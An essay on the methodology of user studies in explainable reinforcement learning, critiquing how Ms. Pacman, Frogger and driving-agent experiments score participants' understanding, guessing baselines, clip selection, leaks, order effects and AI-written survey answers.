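In their 2023 article, Huber and colleagues compare their results with two earlier studies. They write that participants scored 37% of the maximum with saliency maps in the 2020 study, 50% with the new counterfactuals, and 60% with the reward bars that Septon and colleagues tested. They conclude that their counterfactuals came within 10 percentage points of the reward bars, although the bars require a specially designed agent.

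Two of these figures don't match the reported means. The first is close enough, since 2.55 out of 7 is 36%. But 1.65 out of 3 is 55%, not 50%, so by the researchers' own reasoning the gap to the reward bars was only 5 points.

The more serious problem is that the percentages were calculated under different rules. A participant who ticked only power pills for the power pill agent, blue ghosts for the regular agent and ghosts for the fear-ghosts agent would score 3 points out of 7, or 43%, under the 2020 rule and 100% under the 2023 rule.

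The baselines differ just as much. Septon and colleagues' ranking questions had three answer options, so random guesses would be right a third of the time. Someone who ranked normal pills above power pills, and power pills above blue ghosts, for all three Pacman agents would get five of the nine pairs right.

| Study | Reported score | Random answers | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues, 2020 | 37% | −4% | 57% |
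| Huber and colleagues, 2023 | 50% (55% when recalculated) | 7% | 33% |
| Septon and colleagues, Pacman | 60% | 33% | 56% |

(The random scores assume three ticks per agent in 2020 and two in 2023. Septon and colleagues also tested driving agents, for which the baselines may differ.)

The reward bars have the highest percentage, but it is only a little above what a constant answer would score in Pacman. The 2023 result is far above its constant-answer score, and the 2020 result is well below its own. The order of the three percentages is therefore little evidence of which explanation people understood best. These comparisons also don't prove that counterfactuals work better than reward bars, because the agents, questions and participants all differed.

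Examiners face the same difficulty when they set a pass mark. Kanzow and colleagues note that on single-choice questions with five options, students who know half of the answers will average 60%, because they guess a fifth of the rest correctly. The usual correction, which *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* calls formula scoring, deducts 1/(n − 1) points for each wrong answer to a question with n options. With three options, a score of 60% falls to 40% (0.60 − 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.40). This removes the expected benefit of random guessing, but not the benefit of giving the same answer for every agent when that answer happens to be correct for several of them.

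It is fairer to start by comparing each group that saw an explanation with the control group in the same study, because both groups faced the same agents, questions and scoring rule. If the researchers have published which objects each participant ticked, others can also rescore two object-selection studies with a single rule. Answers to a ranking question can't be rescored this way, so a proper comparison of reward bars with counterfactuals would need a new experiment that tests both on the same agents.

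## Designing and scoring a choice between agents

The result of a choice between agents depends on how researchers word the question and how many agents they offer, even though each answer is either right or wrong and so looks easier to score than a list of ticked objects. A participant can also often pick the right agent just by noticing which one gets caught by a ghost.

### What "better" means to a participant

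The answer to "Which agent performs better?" is a judgement about the agents, but the answer to "Which agent would you like to play on your behalf?" also depends on the participant's taste and attitude to risk. Suppose one agent scores 2,000 points in every game, while another scores 4,000 in six games out of ten and nothing in the rest. The second agent averages 2,400 points, so it is the right answer if the answer key uses averages. A participant who understands both agents perfectly may still prefer the first because its score is reliable.

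Amir and Amir used the second wording, as did Huber and colleagues in their 2021 article, but both teams paid participants 10 cents for each correct choice. The bonus gives participants a reason to set their own taste aside, provided they know that the "correct" choice is the agent with the higher average score. Both teams also hid the game score in the videos so that participants couldn't use it to choose.

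Taste probably matters more when people have to work with the agent. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants interacted with several AI agents and favoured those that were considerate of human actions over those that only maximised performance. Scoring those preferences by agent performance would have marked many of them as mistakes.

Researchers can make the question clearer by stating a goal. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, used two agents that have to shoot a dragon on a small grid where trees and walls block the way. One agent walks around walls to keep its costs down, and the other chops through them to finish sooner. Participants studied the agents one at a time, then said which they would choose to minimise cost, however long it took, and which to finish quickly, whatever the cost.

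One group of 63 people had seen counterfactuals from RACCER, a new method that looks for changed situations the agent could easily reach. The other group, of 58 people, had seen counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL, which Huber, Demmler and colleagues tested in 2023. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.62% (p = 0.6509).

These rates correspond to 67 of 126 answers and 68 of 116. Guessing would give 50% on average, and even the higher rate has a 95% confidence interval that just includes 50%. The true interval is probably wider, because each person's two answers are not independent. Anyone who assumes that each agent suits one of the goals will get both questions right or both wrong. The study therefore gives no good evidence that either group knew which agent was which.

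Yet the RACCER group was significantly better at predicting the agents' next actions (76.19% against 70.94%, p = 0.0185). One possible reason is that the agents act alike in many situations, so people can predict most actions without noticing how the agents differ. Participants may also have forgotten which agent was A and which was B.

### The first HIGHLIGHTS experiments

Amir and Amir introduced the choice between Ms. Pacman agents to test whether HIGHLIGHTS summaries help people judge an agent's abilities. Their three agents differed only in how long they had trained:

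| Agent | Training episodes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 200 | 2,262 |
| Medium quality | 400 | 2,732 |
| High quality | 2,000 | 3,826 |

In the first experiment, 40 people compared the agents using three types of summary: clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, clips chosen at random, and the first clips from the agent's play, which are what someone would see if they started watching and ran out of time. Each person compared all three pairs of agents with each type of summary, making nine choices. In the second experiment, 48 other people did the same, but with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries instead of the first clips.

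Amir and Amir show the rates of correct choices in bar charts and report the differences as odds ratios. The odds are the number of correct choices for every wrong one, and the odds ratio is the odds with one summary divided by the odds with another.

| Summaries compared | Experiment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 1 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 1 | 2.38 |
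| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 2 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, low and medium quality only | 2 | 4.2 |

For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, the odds would be 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.38 would raise them to 3.57, which is a rate of 78%. All five differences are statistically significant. (The article gives p = 0.001 for the second row, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.008.)

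In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only for the pair of medium- and high-quality agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the low- and medium-quality agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the low- and high-quality agents were easy to tell apart even with random clips. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better for all three pairs.

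In the 2021 article by Huber and colleagues, the caption and the text identify different pairs of agents as the hardest to compare. The scores show that the caption is correct. The low- and medium-quality agents are the hardest pair because their scores are closest, at 470 points apart. The gap is 1,094 points between the medium- and high-quality agents and 1,564 between the low- and high-quality agents.

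A choice between agents can be hard even when their scores are far apart, because the difficulty also depends on the clips people see. The first clips were particularly misleading for the low- and high-quality agents, the pair with the largest gap in scores. Amir and Amir suspect this was because people saw the best agent taking more risks early in the game. One participant wrote that it "made some risky turns which will end his play".

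Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, they chose significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

### Letting people answer "can't tell"

If participants have to choose one of two agents, the chance score is 50%, but some right answers will be guesses. A "can't tell" option lets people say that they don't know. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) included this option in a study of Breakout agents that had learned to follow a misleading cue.

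The researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The pixels showed one agent the move that an expert agent would most likely make. A second agent, the control, saw random pixels, so it had to learn from the game itself. Both agents learned to imitate the expert and played at least as well as the human baseline. The researchers call the first agent "overfit" because it depends on the hints, but they could not tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

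In a survey, 31 students watched plain videos of the two agents, then the same videos with saliency maps. After each viewing, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy. The correct answer was the control agent.

| Videos | Overfit agent | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without saliency maps | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| With saliency maps | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

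The plain videos gave the students almost no useful information, yet only five of the 31 said they couldn't tell. Offering that option therefore prevents some guesses, but far from all.

Researchers also have to decide how to score "can't tell". If they count it as wrong, the success rate rises from 35% to 58%. If they leave those answers out, it rises from 42% to 69%. If they give half a point, the expected score for a guess, it rises from 44% to 66%. The gain is similar under all three rules because the same number of students chose "can't tell" both times.

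The scoring of "can't tell" matters more when an explanation makes people more willing to guess. Suppose ten people answer "can't tell" before an explanation, learn nothing from it, and guess afterwards. About five will be right. Their total score rises from zero to about five if "can't tell" counts as wrong, but stays at about five if it earns half a point. Half a point is therefore the safer choice, and researchers should also report how many people chose "can't tell".

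The study's main flaw is that every student saw the plain videos before the saliency maps. By the second viewing, they knew the agents and the questions, and some may have taken the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. No group watched the plain videos twice, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 11 correct answers to 18 came from the maps.

A better design would have had a separate group watch the plain videos twice, much like the group that saw real frames in the Space Invaders study by Olson, Khanna and colleagues. Showing the maps first to half the students wouldn't have solved the problem, because anyone who had seen a map highlight the hint pixels would remember them during the plain video.

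The maps probably did help, though. After the plain videos, 67.7% of the students said the overfit agent mainly used the ball to make its decisions. After seeing the maps, 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels. A second viewing of the plain videos seems unlikely to have produced that change. These answers are also better evidence of understanding than the choice between agents, because the students had to identify the flaw.

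### Showing where two agents differ

Researchers usually summarise each agent separately, which can hide the differences people need to see. Two good agents may treat the same situations as important and act the same way in them, even if they behave differently elsewhere. Amir and Amir suggested that summaries of the situations where two agents act differently might work better for comparisons.

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed such a method, called DISAGREEMENTS. It works as follows:

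1. Let one agent, the leader, play the game. In every state, check which action the other agent would take.
2. When the two actions differ, let the other agent play on from that state for a few steps (five in Frogger) and record where it ends up.
3. Return to the state where the agents disagreed and let the leader continue until the next disagreement.
4. Repeat this for ten games, then swap the agents' roles and start again.
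5. Rank the disagreements by importance and show the top five, leaving out near-duplicates. Each clip shows both agents on the same screen.

To measure importance, the method compares the two states that the agents reach after a disagreement:

Importance = |V(leader's final state) − V(other agent's final state)|

Here V is the sum of the two agents' estimates of how good a state is, with each agent's estimates rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

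Amitai and Amir tested the method on three Frogger agents. The best averaged 110,000 points, one with limited vision averaged 55,000, and one with half the training averaged 50,000. Some of the 74 participants saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries, and the others saw separate HIGHLIGHTS videos. The DISAGREEMENTS group chose the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs. In the HIGHLIGHTS group, a single clip of the frog leaping between logs apparently put several people off the best agent, which one of them called "very indecisive".

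The study doesn't show whether the choice of situations or the shared screen caused the result. A third group could have settled this by watching both agents on one screen, starting from situations that HIGHLIGHTS had picked. The answer key for the two weaker agents is also uncertain, because their averages come from ten games each and are only 5,000 points apart. If scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation above about 5,700, the 95% margin of error on the difference is larger than that gap.

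In a second experiment, 45 people watched agents drive on a highway and judged which of two agents showed more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of agents (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one agent happened to show its car only in the bottom lane. The difference for the other pair was not significant (p = 0.187). Participants had no clear preference for either method.

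The importance formula may be one reason for the weaker result. Suppose both agents value the leader's final state at 0.9 and the other agent's at 0.4. The sums are 1.8 and 0.8, so the importance is 1. Now suppose each agent values its own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.4. Both sums are 1.3, so the importance is zero and the clip goes to the bottom of the ranking. Agents with different goals may often disagree in this way, so the formula is better suited to showing which agent is more skilled than what each agent's goals are.

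*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same definition of a disagreement to contrast what two agents prefer. But *(when) Are Contrastive Explanations Of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* found that complete explanations of a policy were generally more effective than contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer.

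A summary that shows only disagreements can also exaggerate how different two agents are. If they choose the same action in 99% of states, participants will see only the other 1%. Researchers should therefore tell participants how often the agents disagree.

### Matching a summary to an agent

Sometimes researchers want to know whether people can recognise an agent, regardless of which agent is better. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) gave participants a summary of one agent and short videos of three agents, and asked which video matched the summary. The agents had to unlock a door in a simple grid world. One headed efficiently for its goal, one could see only a 3-by-3 area, and one acted at random.

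About half of the 192 participants in the analysis read summaries that a language model had written from records of the agents' play, and the rest watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Both groups did better than random guessing, and the differences between them were not significant for any of the three questions (p = 0.305, 0.413 and 0.394). The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so neither group did better on all three.

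Nevertheless, 75.5% of participants thought the written summaries were better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Participants also rated them higher on every measure of satisfaction.

Matching avoids disputes about which agent is better, but people can succeed by noticing surface features. Someone who watches a video of an agent wandering aimlessly can look for another video like it, without working out what the agents are trying to do. The task is harder, and more informative, when the videos show each agent in situations that the summary didn't cover.

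### Using more than two agents

A result from a single pair of agents may depend on peculiarities of those two. Pierson reduced this risk by using a larger pool in her master's thesis at Washington State University, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*. She trained eight Ms. Pacman agents, and each of 232 participants answered questions about two agents from a set of four, which allows six possible pairs.

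Participants saw a video summary, an explanation built from data about the agents' play, or both. They predicted the agents' next moves, identified regions that mattered to the agents and risks the agents faced, and assessed the agents' overall capabilities. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers. Participants' stated trust in an assessment did not directly correlate with their performance, so Pierson recommends measuring the two separately.

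A larger pool leaves fewer people for each comparison. Dividing Pierson's participants evenly among six pairs and three kinds of explanation would have left about 13 people for each combination. That would be enough to check that no single pair accounts for the overall result, but too few to say much about any one pair.

Participants can also rank several agents. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* that rankings are useful because people may have to settle for their second or third choice if their first is too expensive or too slow. They also propose a way to create controlled variations of an agent, which they call mutants, because a ranking task needs many agents. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) reports a study that used about a dozen agents for prediction, ranking and comparison tasks.

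Ranking a dozen agents is demanding because they form 66 pairs. Three or four agents are easier to keep in mind, and researchers can show different sets to different participants.

### What guessing would score

With three agents, a participant can either compare each pair separately or put all three in order. A guesser will get an average of 1.5 pairs right in both cases, but the scores will be distributed differently:

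| Pairs right | Three separate guesses | One random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/6 |

Three separate guesses, one for each pair of agents, can come out in eight ways. Two of these are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A circular answer always gets one or two pairs right. A ranking can't be circular, so it has six possible outcomes, one of which is entirely correct.

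The way people guess matters if researchers count how many got everything right. Of 60 people, about 7.5 would do so by guessing each pair separately, and about 10 by ranking the agents at random. People who compare the pairs separately may still have a ranking in mind, particularly if they can recognise the agents by name or colour from one pair to the next.

Circular answers are also a sign of guessing. A quarter of people who guess separately on all three pairs will give circular answers. If 10% of a group give circular answers, and everyone who isn't guessing has a consistent ranking in mind, about 40% of the group are guessing.

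In matching tasks, the chance of guessing every answer right also depends on whether one answer limits the others. In the study by Admoni and colleagues, each of the three questions had its own set of three videos, so a guesser had a 1 in 27 chance of getting all three right. If participants had to pair three summaries with three videos, using each video once, the chance would be 1 in 6. A guesser would average one right answer in either design.

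### Scoring a ranking

A simple way to score a ranking is Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of agents with the true order:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / total number of pairs

The rank correlation runs from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a completely reversed one, and random rankings average zero. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (2020) also scored rankings by correlation, in its case for systems that answer questions about images. It tracked the correlation between participants' rankings and the true ranking throughout the study, which showed how fast people learned and how accurate their final rankings were.

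Tau treats every error as equally serious. Take two rankings of Amir and Amir's agents, from best to worst:

- Medium, high, low
- High, low, medium

Both rankings have two of the three pairs in the right order, so τ is 1/3 for each. But someone who uses the first ranking to choose an agent will pick the medium-quality one and lose an average of 1,094 points per game, while someone who uses the second will pick the best agent and lose nothing. If the best agent is unavailable, the first ranking leads to the right choice and the second leads to a loss of 470 points. Researchers who care about how well people choose agents can report the expected loss alongside τ.

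### Giving some pairs more weight

Researchers may want some pairs to count more than others, because the choice is harder or a mistake costs more. These two reasons can pull in opposite directions. Here are Amir and Amir's three pairs with invented rates of correct choices:

| Pair | Gap in points | No explanation | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 470 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
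| Medium and high | 1,094 | 70% | 72% | 92% |
| Low and high | 1,564 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If all pairs count equally, both explanations average 79%. Weighting each pair by the gap in points puts Y ahead, 87% to 83%. Weighting each pair by how many people got it wrong without an explanation puts X ahead, 72% to 67%.

Weighting by points makes sense if the study is about the consequences of bad choices, and weighting by difficulty makes sense if it is about telling similar agents apart. Researchers should choose the weighting before they see the results, and take any difficulty weights from a separate pilot study. They should also report results for each pair, so that readers can apply other weights. Amir and Amir instead used a statistical model that accounted for which pair people were comparing, and they tested pairs separately where the effect of the summaries varied.

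### Right choices without a grasp of the strategy

People can often choose the better agent just by looking for signs of success. When Amir and Amir asked participants to explain their choices, one wrote that an agent "has more of the screen cleared". For the hardest pair, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries often mentioned a clip of the weaker agent getting eaten or one of the better agent eating ghosts.

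These reasons are sensible, but a person who relies on them may not know why one agent got caught and the other didn't, or what either would do in a new situation. Relying on them also misleads people when the clips are unrepresentative, as with the frog that seemed indecisive. Amir and Amir recognise that people may give too much weight to particular events, and suggest that summaries should convey how likely each situation is.

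Before recruiting anyone, researchers can check how well a participant could do using only such cues. They count the points and deaths in each agent's clips and pick the agent with more points, or with fewer deaths if the points are equal. If this rule gives the correct answer for all three pairs, a participant could get full marks just by counting. If it fails for one pair and most participants still get that pair right, they must have relied on something else.

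Researchers can also change the goal after participants have chosen an agent. For example, they could ask which agent would score more if eating ghosts earned nothing, and work out the right answer by removing the ghost points from recorded games. This is a good test only if the change affects which agent scores higher. Participants who noticed that the original winner earned most of its points from ghosts would then know to switch, while those who only counted points would tend to stick with it.

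## What else can raise or lower a score

Scores also depend on which clips people saw, what they believed beforehand, the order of the tasks and how hard they tried. So even with a sound answer key and a fair scoring rule, the group with the higher score may not have had the better explanation.

### The choice of moments

Huber and colleagues point out that studies of local explanations typically choose which moments to show implicitly, and their 2020 results suggest how much that choice can matter. With random clips, people who saw saliency maps did worse in object selection and better in the comparison task than people who didn't. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the maps made almost no difference to either score. Researchers who used only one kind of clip would have seen only one of these patterns and might have assumed it held for saliency maps in general.

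Amitai and colleagues found something similar with their driving agents. Their main studies used informative moments, in which the second-best action would have led somewhere clearly better or worse. Reward bars, counterfactual outcomes and the two combined all helped, with no significant difference between them. When they repeated the experiment with less informative moments, picked by how often the agent encountered them, people did worse than chance with every explanation except the combination.

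When this confound is present, an explanation's benefit changes with the moments chosen, so a study that uses only one selection method can't detect it. Researchers can address this by testing every explanation with at least two selection methods, which doubles the number of groups. If that isn't feasible, they can still describe how they chose the moments and limit their conclusions to moments of that kind.

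Clips of critical moments can also give people a false idea of how often something happens. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculated the importance of states in scenarios where Pacman hunts a ghost, and found that the important ones were those where he was relatively close to it. If an agent spends 10% of its steps near a ghost but all five clips come from those steps, a viewer could easily conclude that the agent is always hunting ghosts.

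To detect this, researchers can ask participants what share of the game the agent spends near ghosts and compare their answers with the recording. They can correct the impression by adding ordinary clips, which makes the video longer, or by stating the true frequency next to each clip. The second option takes less time, but it may reveal an answer that participants were supposed to work out.

### Leaks

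In 2020, Huber and colleagues masked the game score because it would have shown participants which agent was doing better. In 2023, they also asked which agent would survive longer, so they cropped out the life counter as well. Participants can still get a hint of how well an agent has done from the number of pills left in the maze, but researchers can't hide the pills without hiding the game.

An explanation can also raise a score by containing the answer. Gyevnar and Towers note that researchers can't use next-action prediction to test an explanation that states the next action. Counterfactual explanations pose the same problem if the question is what would have to change for the agent to act differently, because they show that change.

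Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report a less obvious leak in their own study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. In its goal-identification task, 100 people picked an agent's training goal from a list. The four Ms. Pacman agents had learned to eat dots, to eat power pills and blue ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life quickly. One explanation described the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. Only the agent that tried to lose a life ever expected negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it.

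Participants recognised this agent 50.5% of the time but averaged only about 30% for the other three, where guessing would give 25%. Such a jump for one answer is typical of a leak. Many participants missed the clue, though. Someone who looked only at the sign would always have recognised this agent and guessed among the other three, averaging 50% across all four, whereas participants averaged 34.9%.

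A second goal with negative rewards would have removed the leak but required training another agent. Researchers can also ask about something the explanation doesn't state. Gyevnar and Towers suggest the agent's sub-goal, which is what it is trying to do over the next few actions. However, they know of no objective way to determine the true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label the states by hand.

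### One set of clips or many

In 2020, Huber and colleagues made ten random summaries and distributed them among the participants, in case one was unusually good or bad. They made only one HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary per agent, so everyone who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of the power pill agent saw the same five moments. The method might have picked less helpful moments from another recording of the same agent.

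More participants don't solve this problem. Assume for illustration that summaries from different recordings vary in how helpful they are, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in the mean object-selection score. A group that sees one set of summaries has an uncertainty of 0.5 points from this source, however large the group is. With ten sets, it falls to 0.5 / √10 = 0.16. The uncertainty in the difference between the two groups is then

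√(0.5² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.52 points

The observed difference was one point, or about 1.9 times this figure, before allowing for differences between participants. The published p-value of 0.008 does not account for the clips. The assumed 0.5 may be too high, because HIGHLIGHTS-DIV always searches for the same kind of moment. Amir and Amir had also found a benefit in the comparison task with other agents and clips, so a lucky set of clips is a less likely explanation for the result on that task.

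An effect that comes from particular clips will often be concentrated in one agent or one summary. The ten random summaries provide little evidence about this, because each had only three or four viewers. A better design is to record each agent several times, make a summary from each recording and assign the summaries at random. This mostly takes computing time, though somebody has to check the extra videos, and the analysis has to treat the summaries as a source of variation.

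Towers and colleagues spread their questions across more situations, so no single one could determine the result. They explained what each of the four agents would do in 20 game situations, which made 80 questions per explanation. Each question got only five answers, too few to say much about any one question.

In 2023, Huber and colleagues showed all three groups the same five states per agent, so the choice of states can't explain why the groups differed. However, the study measured the benefit of the counterfactuals on only 15 states, with one counterfactual each.

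### What people believe before they watch

People who have just played Pacman already know that his position matters. To measure how well people can score with such knowledge alone, researchers can add a group that reads the rules, plays the game and answers the questions without seeing any clips. These participants cannot tell the agents apart, so they tick objects only once, and the researchers score that answer against the answer keys for all three agents.

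The table applies the 2020 scoring rule to an imaginary group of this kind:

| Object | Share of the group who tick it | Points for ticking it for all three agents | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 80% | 3 | 2.4 |
| Blue ghosts | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Power pills | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Ghosts | 40% | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Normal pills | 20% | −2 | −0.4 |
| Cherries | 5% | −2 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | 2.3 |

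In the real study, people scored 1.50 with plain random clips and 2.50 with plain HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. If a no-clip group had scored 2.3, the one-point gap would suggest that random clips misled people, not that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips taught them much. Without such a group, nobody can tell which interpretation is right. Adding one would require more participants, but they would need less time and therefore less pay.

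A prior belief can also lead participants to favour one answer whatever the agent. One explanation that Towers and colleagues tested stated only the agent's next action, which reveals little about its goal. Participants recognised the survival agent 46.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, but they also chose "survive" in about 33% of the questions about the other agents. The difference is only about 14 percentage points, so much of the apparent success came from a general preference for that answer.

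Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than lose a life. That preference can't fully explain the answers, because participants chose "lose a life" 86 times but the sensible goal of eating power pills and blue ghosts only 59 times.

In the comparison task, a group shown no clips would have nothing to choose between. Researchers can instead ask participants directly how they think survival relates to points, for example, "If one agent survives much longer than another, which will score more points?" In the 2023 study, believing that the longer-lived agent would score more could cancel out real understanding. Suppose a participant correctly sees that the fear-ghosts agent lives longest but also expects it to score the most. She gets both survival questions right and two of the three questions about points wrong. On the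 third, the agents survive about equally long, so she has to guess. Her average score is 2.5 out of five, the same as if she had guessed every answer.

This belief may help explain why the counterfactuals improved people's understanding of the agents' strategies but not their choices between agents. Huber and colleagues suggest another reason, that participants lacked the expertise to judge which strategy suited which goal. Reporting the survival and points questions separately would show whether the belief was responsible, and would take no extra work.

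### Order and carry-over

In both Ms. Pacman studies, everyone did the retrospection task first, so their comparison scores may be higher than if they had started with the comparison task. In the 2020 study, some participants stopped watching the videos after the retrospection task, so they presumably chose from memory or guessed.

The retrospection and agent-comparison scores were even more closely linked in 2023, when participants saw their own earlier descriptions of the agents while comparing them. Participants had less to remember, but anyone who had misread an agent now saw that mistake presented as fact. The two scores are therefore not independent evidence that a person understood the agents.

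Researchers can detect carry-over by having half the participants compare agents first. If their choices are clearly worse than the other half's, doing the retrospection task first helped. But each order then has only half as many people, and those who compare agents first may do better at retrospection. Giving each task to separate participants avoids both problems but needs twice as many people.

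A study that tests several explanations must also choose whether to show each person one or more of them. Amitai and colleagues used both designs. Showing each person only one prevented learning from one explanation to the next but left more variation between the groups. People who saw three could say which was best. *xSRL* (2024), a project on explaining the safety of agents, assigned each participant to a single study to avoid crossover effects.

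A study can need far fewer participants if everyone sees several explanations. If people's scores with two explanations have a correlation of 0.5, 30 people who see both give as precise a comparison as 120 people split evenly between the two. But someone who has seen reward bars may look for an agent's priorities in every later video, which may raise their score with the next explanation.

Showing explanations in random order balances out the effect of practice if practice helps equally whichever explanation came first, but not if one explanation teaches people more than another. Researchers can check for this by analysing only the results for the explanation each person saw first. In the study by Towers and colleagues, 100 participants saw four explanations in random order, so this check would leave about 25 people for each explanation. The check isn't possible when everyone sees the explanations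 in the same order, as in the Breakout study.

Separate groups can differ by chance. In the 2023 study, 40% of the control group were women, compared with 26% of the group that saw the new counterfactuals, which also had the most positive attitude to AI. Such differences are unsurprising in groups of 20 to 30 people, but a group that likes AI may try harder. Separate groups are still the safer design for testing whether one explanation works better than another, but participants have to see more than one explanation to say which they prefer.

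### How the explanation looks and how much work it takes

Huber and colleagues suspected in 2020 that their saliency maps failed partly because the maps moved. Towers and colleagues used still maps, but participants identified the agent's goal only 22.5% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so holding a map still is evidently not enough to make it helpful. Because Towers and colleagues also used a different kind of map and asked a different question, the results don't show whether movement makes maps less helpful. Testing that would require showing two groups the same maps of the same moments, with the maps moving for one group and still for the other.

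A video may score higher than a still map partly because it shows more of what the agent does. In the study by Towers and colleagues, the best explanation, at 53.0%, was a video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation during training, while people with a still map saw a single moment. Researchers can separate the effect of longer viewing from that of the explanation type by showing every group the same amount of play, although this makes the study longer.

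Technical flaws can lower scores too. To stop the 2020 videos from flickering, the researchers merged each frame with the one before it, which made red pellets show through the blue ghosts. This may have made blue ghosts harder to recognise without favouring any group, since all four groups saw it. In 2023, only the groups with counterfactuals saw distorted pictures, and some participants complained about them.

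Explanations also give people more to do. In 2023, the groups with counterfactuals read an extra introduction, passed an extra quiz and moved a slider under each state. The added work could lower their scores by tiring them, or raise their scores by making them study each state for longer, even if the counterfactuals were useless. Signs of overload include more people dropping out and worse answers towards the end. Answer times may help, but Gyevnar and Towers call them "very noisy".

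Participants' complaints about an explanation are not a reliable sign of low scores. One of Amitai and colleagues' participants called the combined explanation "too confusing for me", but it produced the highest scores. The best way to control for the extra time that explanations take is to give the control group an equally long task with the same states, such as describing what is happening in each. Researchers then have to pay participants for the added time, and the task may itself help people understand the agent.

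### Careless participants and answers written by AI

People who don't try will score near chance with any explanation, which makes a good one look worse than it is. Researchers use quizzes, bonuses and viewing checks to prevent this. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) promised participants 50 cents for high-quality answers and then paid it to everyone. The promise can still motivate people, as long as they don't know in advance that everyone will be paid.

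In 2020, Huber and colleagues let participants skip videos, because people forced to watch might press play and look away. They scored each person by counting pauses, with one point added for watching a video to the end and one subtracted for not starting it. Participants needed three points across the three retrospection videos and six across the six comparison videos. This catches people who skip everything, but someone who paused one video five times and never started the other two would also reach three. A question about something that happened in each video would be a better check, though it might draw attention to that event.

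Towers and colleagues asked comprehension questions at the start but included no later attention checks, which they say they would add if they ran the study again.

Participants may now have chatbots write their answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded participants' keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if someone copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted text into every open question, or admitted to using AI. Where they had disabled pasting, they judged each response individually.

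| Platform and version | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, standard | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, longer survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, asked not to use AI | 50 | None |
| Mechanical Turk, standard | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The researchers suspected AI use but couldn't confirm it, and some people may have used it only to polish their own words. The samples are also small and concern one topic. But the gap between the platforms is very large, and many studies of agents recruited their participants on Mechanical Turk. The 2020 Ms. Pacman study predates ChatGPT, but anyone who repeats it on Mechanical Turk today can't assume that participants wrote the descriptions themselves.

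Participants' use of AI chatbots could affect open and multiple-choice retrospection questions differently. On one open question, suspected AI answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the other answers. A chatbot that hasn't seen the clips could similarly list several common Pacman strategies, some of which would earn points. On multiple-choice questions, suspected AI users seem to have been careless, since 67.4% passed the comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. If 30% of each study group tick boxes at random, a true difference of 20 percentage points between groups shrinks to 14, and if 84% do, it shrinks to about three.

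Signs that participants may have used AI include long, similar answers from different people and one description repeated for every agent. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding simple open questions. When they asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle". Researchers need participants' consent to record keystrokes and will sometimes suspect an honest person who drafted an answer elsewhere.

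Asking people not to use AI takes little effort, but the evidence that it works is weak. On Prolific, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. Disabling paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but 29.4% of the responses were then low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Quizzes still help, particularly if researchers record the first attempt. People who can retry a quiz until they pass, as in the Ms. Pacman studies, may pass by trial and error.

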